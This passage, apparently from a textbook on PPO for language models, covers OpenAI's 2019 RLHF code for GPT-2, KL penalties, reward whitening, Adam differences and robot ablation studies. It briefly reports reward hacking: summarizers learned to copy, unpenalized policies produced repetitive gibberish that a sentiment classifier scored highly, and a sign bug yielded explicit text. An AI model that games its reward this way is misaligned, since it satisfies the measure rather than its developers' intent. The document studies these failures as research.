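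*B*<sub>noise</sub> is the gradient noise scale. If the batch is a tenth of this size, a step makes 9% of the maximum possible progress, and doubling the batch raises this to 17%. If the batch is ten times the noise scale, a step makes 91% of the maximum, and doubling the batch raises this only to 95%, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

If the loss curves equally in every direction, *H* cancels and the formula becomes much easier to measure:

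$$B_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The simple noise scale is the total variance of the gradient's components, tr(Σ), divided by the squared length of the true gradient, |*G*|². A system with several GPUs can estimate it with little extra computation. The expected squared length of a gradient measured on a batch of size *B* is |*G*|² + tr(Σ)/*B*, so measuring the squared length on each GPU's share of the data and again after averaging the gradients across GPUs gives two equations for the two unknowns.

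Over a whole training run, the same theory predicts the number of gradient steps *S* and examples *D* needed to reach a given level of performance:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

At the critical batch size *B*<sub>crit</sub>, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. McCandlish and colleagues found *B*<sub>crit</sub> by training at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate separately for each. They compared this value with the measured noise scale.

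| Task | Average noise scale (frames) | Average critical batch size (frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Atari games | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one player against one | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five | 24,000,000 | Over 8,000,000 (estimated) |

The prediction is rough, and for one-against-one Dota it was ten times too low. Full runs at many batch sizes would have taken too much compute for the five-player game, so the last entry is an estimate based on the batch size the Dota team was already using. The Atari tests also used A2C, another policy gradient method, instead of PPO. Still, the noise scale correctly predicted that Dota could use much larger batches than Atari. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that five-player Dota had a higher noise scale because its situations are more varied, and they expected sparse rewards and long episodes to raise the noise scale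 too.

The noise scale usually grows during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise remains. In five-player Dota it was only about 100,000 at the start. This fits the results of Berner and colleagues, who measured only a 2.5-fold speed-up early in training from a batch eight times as large. By the formula for *S*, that speed-up implies a critical batch size of about 270,000. A batch of a million timesteps was therefore inefficient in the first week but could be efficient later.

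### One shared network in OpenAI Five

The OpenAI Five network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from one step to the next. Separate output layers turned the LSTM's state into action probabilities and the critic's prediction. Gradients from both the policy and critic losses flowed back into the LSTM.

Sharing saved a lot of computation, because a separate critic of the same size would have nearly doubled the number of parameters. It can also improve the policy's features. To predict future reward in Dota, a network must recognize which team is ahead and which heroes are in danger, and good play depends on the same information.

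As in Atari, the policy and critic objectives both update the shared weights, so a large error in the critic's predictions can change those weights in ways that make the policy worse. Lowering the coefficient on the critic's loss reduces this risk but slows the critic's learning in the shared layers. OpenAI Five used coefficients between 0.25 and 1 during its run.

Berner and colleagues did not report a comparison between the shared network and separate ones. They wrote that they had set many details for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests, because full experiments were too expensive. OpenAI Five's success shows that a shared network can work at this scale, but it is not evidence that sharing was better.

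### A critic with extra information in Dactyl

Dactyl's policy and critic were separate networks with the same architecture, each with its own LSTM. The policy received 22 numbers: the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the goal. The critic received these and 63 more, including the angles and velocities of the hand's joints and the velocity of the block. The simulator added noise only to the policy's inputs.

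The physical hand couldn't measure some of these quantities reliably, so a policy that depended on them might have failed outside the simulator. The critic could use them because it was needed only in training. Such a critic is now called a privileged critic. A baseline can use the extra inputs without biasing the gradient because they don't depend on the sampled action, but with λ = 0.95 the critic's errors could still bias it.

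The idea came from Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* ("actor" is another name for the policy). They trained simulated robots with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and gave the policy camera images and the critic the simulator's full state. The critic learned faster from the compact state than it would have from images, so the policy got better updates. Training improved significantly on tasks such as picking up a block, and the resulting policies worked on a real robot. Pinto and colleagues credited the idea of giving the policy and critic different inputs to earlier work on multi-agent systems.

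Their tests provide less evidence about information that is truly hidden. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) points out that each image gave an almost complete and unobstructed view of the workspace. The improvement may therefore have come mainly from giving the critic a simpler input.

In the Dactyl paper, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a similar reason for their design, that the critic would have less to infer, but did not compare it with an ordinary critic. In their test of memory on the physical hand, the median number of consecutive successful rotations was 13 when both networks had an LSTM, 3.5 when only the critic had one, and 3 when neither did. Each median comes from only ten trials, but the results suggest that a more capable critic could not make up for a policy without memory.

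A privileged critic also can't share layers with the policy, as the critic in OpenAI Five did, because hidden information would reach the policy through them. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, also used a critic that saw the full game state. Berner and colleagues noted that this had improved AlphaStar's training and called it a promising direction for Dota. Researchers later tried privileged critics for language models, for example by showing the critic a reference answer.

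### Evidence for separate networks

Experiments on control tasks mostly favour separate networks. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) compared over 50 implementation choices by training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks. Separate networks generally did better, in line with the ICLR Blog Track result on simple tasks. But the input in control tasks is usually a short list of positions and velocities, so sharing features has little benefit.

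*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) introduced a way to keep shared features while reducing the conflict between the policy and value objectives. It uses a separate critic, adds a second value output to the policy network, and alternates between two training phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy as usual. In the less frequent auxiliary phase, the policy network learns to predict future reward through its extra output, which adds useful features to its layers. A KL penalty keeps its action probabilities close to their values before the phase.

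The method outperformed PPO on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels and image inputs. This suggests that features learned from predicting reward can help the policy if the critic's loss does not interfere with every update.

The method can also train the critic for more passes than the policy. *Syllabus* (2024), a paper on choosing training levels, tested a way of selecting levels that relies on the critic's predictions. That selection method did worse than random selection when the critic trained for one pass, but matched it when the critic trained for three.

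All these experiments began with untrained networks. A pretrained language model already has useful features, so sharing parameters with the critic helps it less, and a bad critic update can do more damage. A separate critic as large as the language model takes a lot of memory and compute, but OpenAI's RLHF projects began using separate value networks in 2020.

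## OpenAI's first PPO code for language models, 2019

OpenAI's first RLHF project for text, published in September 2019, still used one network for both the policy and the critic. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used PPO to fine-tune the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. Two were to continue a book excerpt for 24 tokens in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts or news articles in up to 75 tokens. For each prompt, people chose the best of four samples, and their choices trained the reward model.

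The continuation tasks needed few labels. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. The summarization models had 60,000 labels and mostly learned to copy. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labelers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because copying is easy to check for. PPO had optimized its reward well, but the reward was flawed. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), acknowledged that the labelers' preferences did not always match the company's own.

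OpenAI also released code for a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra later rebuilt it in PyTorch and described its details in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). Their learning curves almost exactly matched those of the original code on the two continuation tasks. They did not try to fully reproduce the summarization results, because a run took almost four days and training was brittle. The match is good evidence that they understood the code, but only for short responses.

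The table compares the 2019 code with Baselines, the library that supplied its version of PPO.

| Part | Baselines | 2019 language-model code | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage estimates | GAE, λ = 0.95 | GAE, λ = 0.95 | Copied |
| Clipping | Policy and critic | Policy and critic | Copied |
| Advantages | Whitened in each minibatch | Whitened in each minibatch | Copied |
| Passes over each batch | 4 (Atari) or 10 (robots) | 4 | Copied |
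| Learning rate | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Copied |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 | 1 | Changed |
| Critic | Shared (Atari) or separate (robots) | Value head on the policy network, initially zero | Changed |
| Reward scale | Adjusted during training (robots) | Reward model rescaled on the reference model's samples | Changed |
| KL penalty from the starting model | None | At every token, with an adaptive coefficient | New |
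| Sampling temperature | None | Logits divided by the temperature | New |
| Dropout | None | Turned off | New |

### The copied parts

Ziegler and colleagues kept the Baselines defaults for every PPO setting they did not list. They made four passes over each batch, as Baselines did for Atari, but treated the whole batch as one minibatch. Each batch produced 4 gradient steps, compared with 16 for Atari and 320 for robots. For the continuation tasks, a batch held 1,024 responses, or 24,576 tokens, and a run of 2 million responses took about 7,800 gradient steps. The initial learning rate for these tasks was 0.0000141, about a twentieth of the Baselines rate for robots. Summarization used half the continuation rate.

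The code also kept the clipped critic loss. If *V*<sub>old</sub> is the prediction at the time of the rollout, the loss at each token is

$$\max\Big(\big(V_\theta - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - V^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big)$$

Once a prediction has moved more than ε towards its target, the second term is larger and has no gradient, so that prediction stops contributing to the critic's updates until the next batch. As with the policy, this discourages large changes without preventing them.

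Many of these settings spread to later libraries. A PPO configuration file on Hugging Face has the same learning rate of 0.0000141, along with λ = 0.95 and a clip range of 0.2. The file closely resembles the older defaults of the company's TRL library. The GAE function in verl, another training library, is adapted from TRL's.

### Discount, critic and reward scale

Discounting suited walking robots because the effect of one motor push soon fades, but the first sentence of a response can determine the quality of the whole. Even with these short responses, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 would have reduced the final score, as counted at the first token, by 21% for a 24-token continuation and 52% for a 75-token summary. Lambert adds that γ = 1 helps the algorithm treat all tokens as parts of a single action. Because the responses have a fixed length, the return stays finite without discounting.

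But λ stayed at 0.95, so the last residual in a 75-token summary has a weight of 0.95<sup>74</sup>, or about 2%, in the first token's advantage. As in OpenAI Five, the early tokens must get most of their credit for a good ending through the critic's predictions.

The critic was a value head on the policy's network. In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, this head adds only a bias and 1,280 weights, one for each number in the hidden state.

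The value head's weights all began at zero, so its first prediction was zero for every text. This was a sensible starting point because the reward model's average score on the initial policy was also zero. It also protected the pretrained network at the start, because the critic's gradient reaches the shared layers only through the value head's weights. While those weights are zero, even a large prediction error cannot change the layers that produce the text.

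The reward model was a separate network, initialized from the same language model as the policy. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share parameters between the two and failed. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million responses for the policy. Keeping both tasks working in one network required many passes over the labels, which led to overfitting.

The reward model's scale was arbitrary. It learned from choices among four responses, with the loss based on the probability

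$$P(\text{choose } b) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{R(x,y_i)}}$$

As in the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so the labelers' choices do not determine where zero should be. The spread of scores can also vary from one trained reward model to another, which affects PPO because the effect of a given KL coefficient depends on how large the scores are. This was especially important in the experiments that collected labels during training, where Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a new random output layer.

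They fixed the scale by generating responses with the reference model, scoring them, and measuring the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. The code then replaced each score with

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The code normalized reward scores by subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ, so a raw score of 7 becomes 2 if μ = 3 and σ = 2. It calculated μ and σ before and after training the reward model and kept them fixed while PPO ran. As the policy improves, its average score can therefore rise above zero, which would not happen if the code recentered the scores on every batch.

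Continuations shown to people had to stop at a period between tokens 16 and 24. A response with no period there received a score of −1 during PPO training, which on the fixed scale was one standard deviation below the reference model's average.

### The KL penalty in the reward

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to preserve GPT-2's fluency and keep its text close to the samples that people had judged. For each sampled response, they subtracted a log-ratio from the score:

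$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference model. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the code could divide the penalty among them:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

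Here π<sub>old</sub> is the policy that generated the response. The term gives an immediate negative reward for a sampled token that is more probable under π<sub>old</sub> than under the reference model, and a positive one if the token is less probable. Its expected value under π<sub>old</sub> is never positive, because KL divergence is never negative.

There is a mathematical reason for putting the penalty in the reward. The gradient of the KL divergence is

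$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last term is zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not change the expected policy gradient. A penalty in the reward provides the first term, which is an ordinary policy gradient with the log-ratio in place of the score. Differentiating the sampled log-ratio directly would give only the last term, so on average it would not restrain the policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare penalties in the reward with penalties added as a separate loss, as in GRPO. They argue that developers may have chosen the separate losses for how well they estimate the value of the KL divergence, overlooking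 their role in optimization.

The penalty also determines what the best policy looks like. For a fixed reward model, it is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z(x)* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows that the expected reward after the penalty equals β log *Z(x)* − β*D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>opt</sub>), which is highest when π = π<sub>opt</sub>. For example, if β = 0.5 and two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a response that scores 1 point more becomes *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the other.

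Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to test PPO. They replaced the human judgments with a known sentiment classifier and estimated the best reward available at each KL divergence. After 2 million responses, the small GPT-2's reward was still well below this estimate, but more training closed most of the gap. In this test, PPO slowly approached a nearly optimal solution.

Without the KL penalty, the same task produced repeated fragments such as "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated as 99.97% positive. The text was still gibberish when the researchers added an entropy bonus. The final system omitted this bonus because the KL penalty partly served the same purpose. An entropy bonus keeps a policy varied but, unlike the reference model, does not favour fluent English over nonsense. These samples are the paper's clearest evidence that any single addition was necessary.

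The equation in Ziegler and colleagues' paper subtracts the penalty, β times the log-ratio, from the score. The definition of the RLHF reward in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for TRL's implementation, does the same. The written example in the Hugging Face article adds the penalty instead, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

Sign errors are not always obvious from the output. While changing their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The resulting model sought bad ratings but still wrote natural language. The labeling instructions called for very low ratings for sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

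### The adaptive KL coefficient

Two runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\, e)$$

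β rises when the divergence is above the target, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and falls when the divergence is below it. The limit of 0.2 lets β change by only 2% per batch, so a sudden jump in the divergence has little immediate effect, and doubling β takes at least 35 batches.

The released settings started β at 0.15 with a target of 6 nats (units of natural logarithm) for both continuation tasks, although the paper gives a target of 10 for sentiment. At 6 nats, the policy typically assigns its own response about 400 times the probability the reference model does. Over a 24-token response, this averages 0.25 nats per token, a modest change to each choice. For summarization, the researchers fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

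PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements the same rule and credits it to Ziegler and colleagues. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, TRL deleted its version in a later rewrite, and developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or no penalty. A fixed coefficient is simpler and keeps the objective the same throughout training, although a KL target makes experiments comparable.

### Temperature and dropout

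Language models often produce better text at a temperature *T* below 1. The model divides its logits by *T* before converting them to probabilities, so a lower *T* makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at *T* = 1 and 95% at *T* = 0.7. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for the continuation tasks and Reddit summaries, and 0.5 for news summaries.

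PPO must use the same division when it computes log-probabilities for training. Otherwise, the gradient and the KL penalty are computed for a different policy from the one that generated the responses. Ziegler and colleagues built the division into the initial model, so both the policy and the reference model included it. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues found that leaving it out made the KL divergence rise faster than expected and hurt performance.

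OpenAI also turned off dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by randomly setting some of a network's internal values to zero during training. With dropout, the network can give the same token a different probability on each pass. The ratio of new to old probabilities would then differ from 1 before PPO had changed any parameters, and PPO could clip tokens because of random noise. The small policy networks in Baselines had no dropout, so this problem did not arise in control tasks.

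### One response through the pipeline

The example below uses a three-token response to the prompt "usually". The log-probabilities and the score of 0.4 come from the Hugging Face article, and the critic's values are invented. The settings are β = 0.15, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. This one response is the whole minibatch, to keep the arithmetic short.

| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.321 | −4.998 | −3.869 |
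| Log-probability, policy | −3.653 | −5.041 | −3.234 |
| Log-ratio | −0.332 | −0.043 | 0.635 |
| KL term (−0.15 × log-ratio) | 0.050 | 0.006 | −0.095 |
| Reward-model score | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |
| Whitened reward | −0.416 | −0.745 | 1.522 |
| Critic's value | 0.200 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Residual | −0.116 | −0.245 | 0.522 |
| Advantage | 0.122 | 0.251 | 0.522 |
| Whitened advantage | −1.057 | −0.286 | 1.342 |

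The policy's probability of "would" has risen from 2.1% to 3.9%, so that token gets a penalty of 0.095. The other two tokens have become less likely, so they get small positive terms. The score is added at the last token.

The code then whitens the rewards without shifting their mean. It subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, and adds μ back:

$$r' = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

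Here μ = 0.120 and σ = 0.132. The last term is −0.794 for every token, which is why the first two rewards become negative. The 2019 code generated the same number of tokens for every response, so the term added the same total to each and did not affect comparisons between them. If lengths varied, the term would act as a reward or penalty for each additional token.

Whitening can also enlarge the rewards. Suppose the scores in a batch of 24-token responses have mean 0 and variance 1, and all other rewards are zero. The standard deviation over all tokens is 1/√24 ≈ 0.204, so whitening multiplies the scores by about 4.9. The critic has to predict returns on this larger scale, which varies from batch to batch.

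GAE works backwards from the last token, whose residual is 1.522 + 0 − 1 = 0.522. The second advantage is −0.245 + 0.95 × 0.522 = 0.251, and the first is −0.116 + 0.95 × 0.251 = 0.122. Adding the critic's values to the advantages gives the critic's training targets of 0.322, 0.751 and 1.522. The code computes these targets before whitening the advantages, so the critic still learns to predict returns.

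The last step whitens the advantages, this time shifting their mean to zero. All three advantages were positive, but the first two were below the mean, so they become negative. PPO will therefore lower the probability of "," and "he" and raise that of "would". In a real batch, the mean is taken over thousands of tokens from many responses, so every token in a good response can have a positive advantage.

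Whitening the advantages also removes most of the effect of whitening the rewards. If all the rewards and critic values were five times as large, the advantages would be too, and dividing by their standard deviation would cancel the difference, so the scale of the rewards matters mainly for the critic's loss. Swift, a more recent library, turns reward whitening off by default but keeps the 2019 values of γ, λ and the clip range.

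Whitening can give different results when code is moved between TensorFlow and PyTorch. TensorFlow's function divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values *n*, while PyTorch's default divides by *n* − 1. For nine example rewards, Huang and colleagues got variances of 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch. With 24,576 tokens, the difference is negligible.

### The same Adam setting in two libraries

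A larger discrepancy came from the optimizer. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each parameter's gradient and a running average *v* of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that parameters with small gradients still move. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them early in training, and the two libraries apply the correction differently:

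$$\Delta\theta_{\text{TensorFlow}} = -\frac{\alpha_t\, m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{PyTorch}} = -\frac{\alpha_t\, m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon\sqrt{1 - b_2^t}}$$

Here α<sub>t</sub> is the corrected learning rate and *b*₂ is the decay rate of *v*, usually 0.999. At the first step, the square root after ε is 0.032, so PyTorch's constant is effectively 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's. It approaches TensorFlow's value over the next few thousand steps.

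The difference matters only for parameters with small gradients. With ε = 0.00001 and a gradient of 0.0001, TensorFlow's first step is 24% of the learning rate, while PyTorch's is 91%. With a gradient of 0.01, the figures are 97% and almost 100%.

To isolate the effect, Huang and colleagues recorded prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's code and trained on them for two epochs with different versions of Adam.

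| After two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.0046 | 0.020 | 0.0052 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |

PyTorch's version clipped 4.4 times as many ratios and moved the policy about six times as far, as measured by KL divergence. Copying TensorFlow's formula into PyTorch removed nearly all the difference, which is strong evidence that the formula caused it. The table also shows that some ratios moved far outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 despite clipping.

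In complete runs, the smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version of Adam. With GPT-2 XL, the largest, PyTorch's Adam caused more aggressive updates and larger spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model, especially on the sentiment task. In one run the divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the target of 6. Huang and colleagues considered this a sign of over-optimization, and suggested that the early updates could compound because a larger divergence increases the penalty in the next batch's rewards.

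## What control ablations found, and which details had no place in text, 2020–2022

OpenAI's 2019 language-model code copied many details from Baselines that the PPO paper barely mentions. The main ablation studies, which change or remove parts of an algorithm to measure their effect, appeared a year later and covered only simulated robots. They found that some of these details mattered more than PPO's clipped objective. One of the most important, normalizing the policy's inputs, does not apply to text. The language-model code kept two others that helped little or not at all in the robot experiments.

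### Code details and PPO's lead over TRPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, identified nine such details in Baselines. It clips the critic's loss, rescales and clips rewards, normalizes and clips observations, initializes weights with orthogonal matrices, lowers the learning rate during training, uses tanh activations, and limits the combined size of the gradients.

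The researchers had enough compute to test every combination of four details: critic clipping, reward scaling, orthogonal initialization and a falling learning rate. For each of the 16 combinations, they tuned the learning rate and trained five agents on each of two robots. The last three details had large effects, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores. Critic clipping showed no clear benefit.

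They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without the details to separate the effect of the details from that of the algorithm. Each score below is an average over at least 80 agents.

| | Walker2d (two legs) | Hopper (one leg) | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
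| PPO with the details but no policy clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Walker2d, the usual version of PPO scored 501 points higher than plain TRPO, but PPO without the details scored 56 points lower. On Hopper, removing the details cut PPO's lead over plain TRPO from 470 points to 99. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details scored 224 points higher than the usual version of PPO. Across the three robots, switching algorithms changed the score by at most 242 points, while adding the details changed it by up to 557.

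The evidence that clipping the policy is unnecessary is weaker. The version without clipping fell well short of full PPO on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues also gave this version and TRPO with the details an advantage in tuning, because they searched for the best combination of details for each but used the standard Baselines combination for full PPO.

The details also changed how far the policy moved in each update, which clipping is supposed to control. On Humanoid, the largest probability ratios regularly exceeded 1 + ε with or without the details, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. This divergence rose throughout training without the details, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

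### A wider test on five robots

The 2020 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues that favoured separate policy and critic networks also tested most of the other details. The researchers varied one group of related settings at a time and kept the rest close to the Baselines defaults, because choosing all 50 or so at random would have produced mostly agents that learned nothing. For normalization and clipping, they tried 2,000 random combinations on each robot and ran each one three times. They judged each option by the 95th-percentile score among the combinations that used it, which approximates its performance after moderate tuning.

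| Detail | Effect on the five robots |
|---|---|
| Observation normalization | Crucial on all except Hopper |
| Normalizing the critic's targets | Crucial on two, slightly helpful on two, harmful on Walker2d |
| Normalizing advantages in each minibatch | Little effect |
| Clipping the critic's loss | Harmful at every threshold tested |
| Limiting the size of the gradient | Small gain |
| Lowering the learning rate to zero | Small gain on three, 15% on a four-legged robot, none on one |
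| Smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer | Large gain, including 66% on Humanoid |

The 2019 language-model code used advantage normalization and critic clipping, the two least useful entries in this table.

The results for the policy's objective favoured PPO more than Engstrom and colleagues' results did. PPO's clipped objective was the best of six on four robots and among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient did badly, probably because it cannot correct for data that goes out of date over several passes.

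In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) argue instead that PPO does well mainly because its many passes and minibatches train the critic thoroughly, while clipping stops the same gradient steps from moving the policy too far. When they gave the plain policy gradient more critic updates per batch, it matched or beat PPO on standard robot tasks. PPO failed on Hopper when each pass used the whole batch in a single gradient step, and its critic's errors were large.

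The 2019 language-model code copied the four passes that Baselines used for Atari, but it didn't copy the amount of critic training. It took only one gradient step in each pass, so its critic got a quarter as many updates per batch. The result on Hopper doesn't show that this was too few for text, where the batches and the network were much larger.

All of these studies used robots, so they are weak evidence about text. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) warned that researchers had chosen many standard settings by their performance on MuJoCo and Atari. They built simple tasks on which those settings failed.

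### Details with no counterpart in text

The ICLR Blog Track's checklist of 37 PPO implementation details covers more of OpenAI Baselines than the ablations do. It lists 13 core details, 9 for Atari, 9 for robotics, 5 for recurrent networks and 1 for compound actions. Twenty of the 37 have no counterpart in ordinary RLHF.

| Part of the checklist | Details with no counterpart |
|---|---|
| Atari (8 of 9) | Idle steps at the start, frame skipping, ending the episode when a life is lost, pressing "fire" to start, image resizing, sign-clipped rewards, frame stacking, pixel scaling |
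| Robots (6 of 9) | Gaussian actions, the same spread of actions in every state, independent action components, action clipping, observation normalization, observation clipping |
| Recurrent networks (5 of 5) | Initializing the LSTM's weights, starting its memory at zero, resetting the memory after each episode, keeping steps in order, rebuilding the memory during training |
| Compound actions (1 of 1) | Multiplying the probabilities of several simultaneous choices |

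**Input scale.** Baselines reduces each Atari image from 210 × 160 colour pixels to 84 × 84 grey ones and divides their values, which range from 0 to 255, by 255. Without this division, the KL divergence exploded on the first update in informal tests for the checklist. Robot observations mix quantities such as positions and velocities, so Baselines subtracts each quantity's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation, which keeps the largest numbers from dominating a randomly initialized network.

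A token is an index that selects a learned vector, so it has no numerical size of this kind. Pretraining has already adapted the later layers to these vectors, and normalizing the vectors again with running statistics would give the layers inputs they were not trained on. This normalization was crucial for most of the robots, but it would probably harm a language model.

Baselines uses frame skipping in Atari, repeating each action for four frames, because advancing the game takes much less computation than running the policy network. The agent can then play about four times as many games for little extra computation. In text generation, running the network takes almost all the computation. The state changes only when the model adds a token, so repeating each action would mean repeating each token, which would ruin the response.

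Frame stacking gives the network the last four images together, because one image shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. A language model already receives all the earlier tokens within its context window.

Scores vary widely between Atari games, so Baselines replaces every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1. This allows the same learning rate to work for many games, but the agent can't tell a large reward from a small one. An RLHF run normally uses one reward model, and the size of its score is useful information. Clipping rewards this way would also turn every small KL term into a reward of +1 or −1, as large as the clipped score for the whole response.

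Baselines also ends the training episode when the player loses a life. The agent's value estimate then includes no reward after that point, even if the game continues, which discourages the agent from losing lives. Some researchers later advised against this practice. Ending episodes this way has no equivalent in text generation, because a response has no lives to lose before it ends.

Another detail is code that presses the fire button in games that don't start until it is pressed. The checklist reports, based on informal conversations, that nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where this code came from.

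In robotics, PPO samples a continuous force for each motor from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the policy network. The sample can fall outside the motor's permitted range, so Baselines clips it before sending it to the simulator but trains on the original value. A language model instead computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Any sampled token is valid, so no clipping is needed, and training uses exactly the token that the model produced.

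Normal distributions can also make training unstable. If *a* is the sampled action, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation, the gradient with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

For an action two standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean has magnitude 2/σ. As the policy becomes more certain and σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient grows from 4 to 40. Hsu and colleagues showed how this can destabilize training, using a task that rewarded only a narrow range of actions. The policy learned to concentrate on that range, but a single unusual sample could then move it far outside, where it received only random rewards. For a language model, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to any logit always lies between −1 and 1, so this cause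 of instability is absent.

PPO has a different weakness when actions are discrete. In another of their tasks, half of the actions gave no reward, almost all the others gave about 0.5, and one gave 1. With 100 actions, PPO settled on a mediocre one in about half of the runs, because it kept raising the probability of mediocre actions before it had tried the best one. The problem worsened as the number of actions rose from 10 to 100. A language model has about 1,000 times that many, but pretraining has already made most of them very unlikely. PPO could still miss good tokens that the pretrained model rarely produces.

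The checklist treats several simultaneous choices as independent, an assumption that is unnecessary for text. For a robot with several motors, Baselines multiplies the probabilities of the separate forces. The probability of a language model's response is also a product, but each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, so the product is exact.

Baselines must reset an LSTM's hidden state, which holds its memory, after every episode. During training, it must also process the steps in order from a saved copy of the hidden state, or the recomputed action probabilities would not match those from the rollout. A transformer has no hidden state to restore from an earlier batch, because it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a response from the text in one pass.

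The remaining 17 details have counterparts in text, including the diagnostic measurements. The RLHF code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still logs the approximate KL divergence and the share of clipped ratios, as Baselines did.

### Details that text replaced

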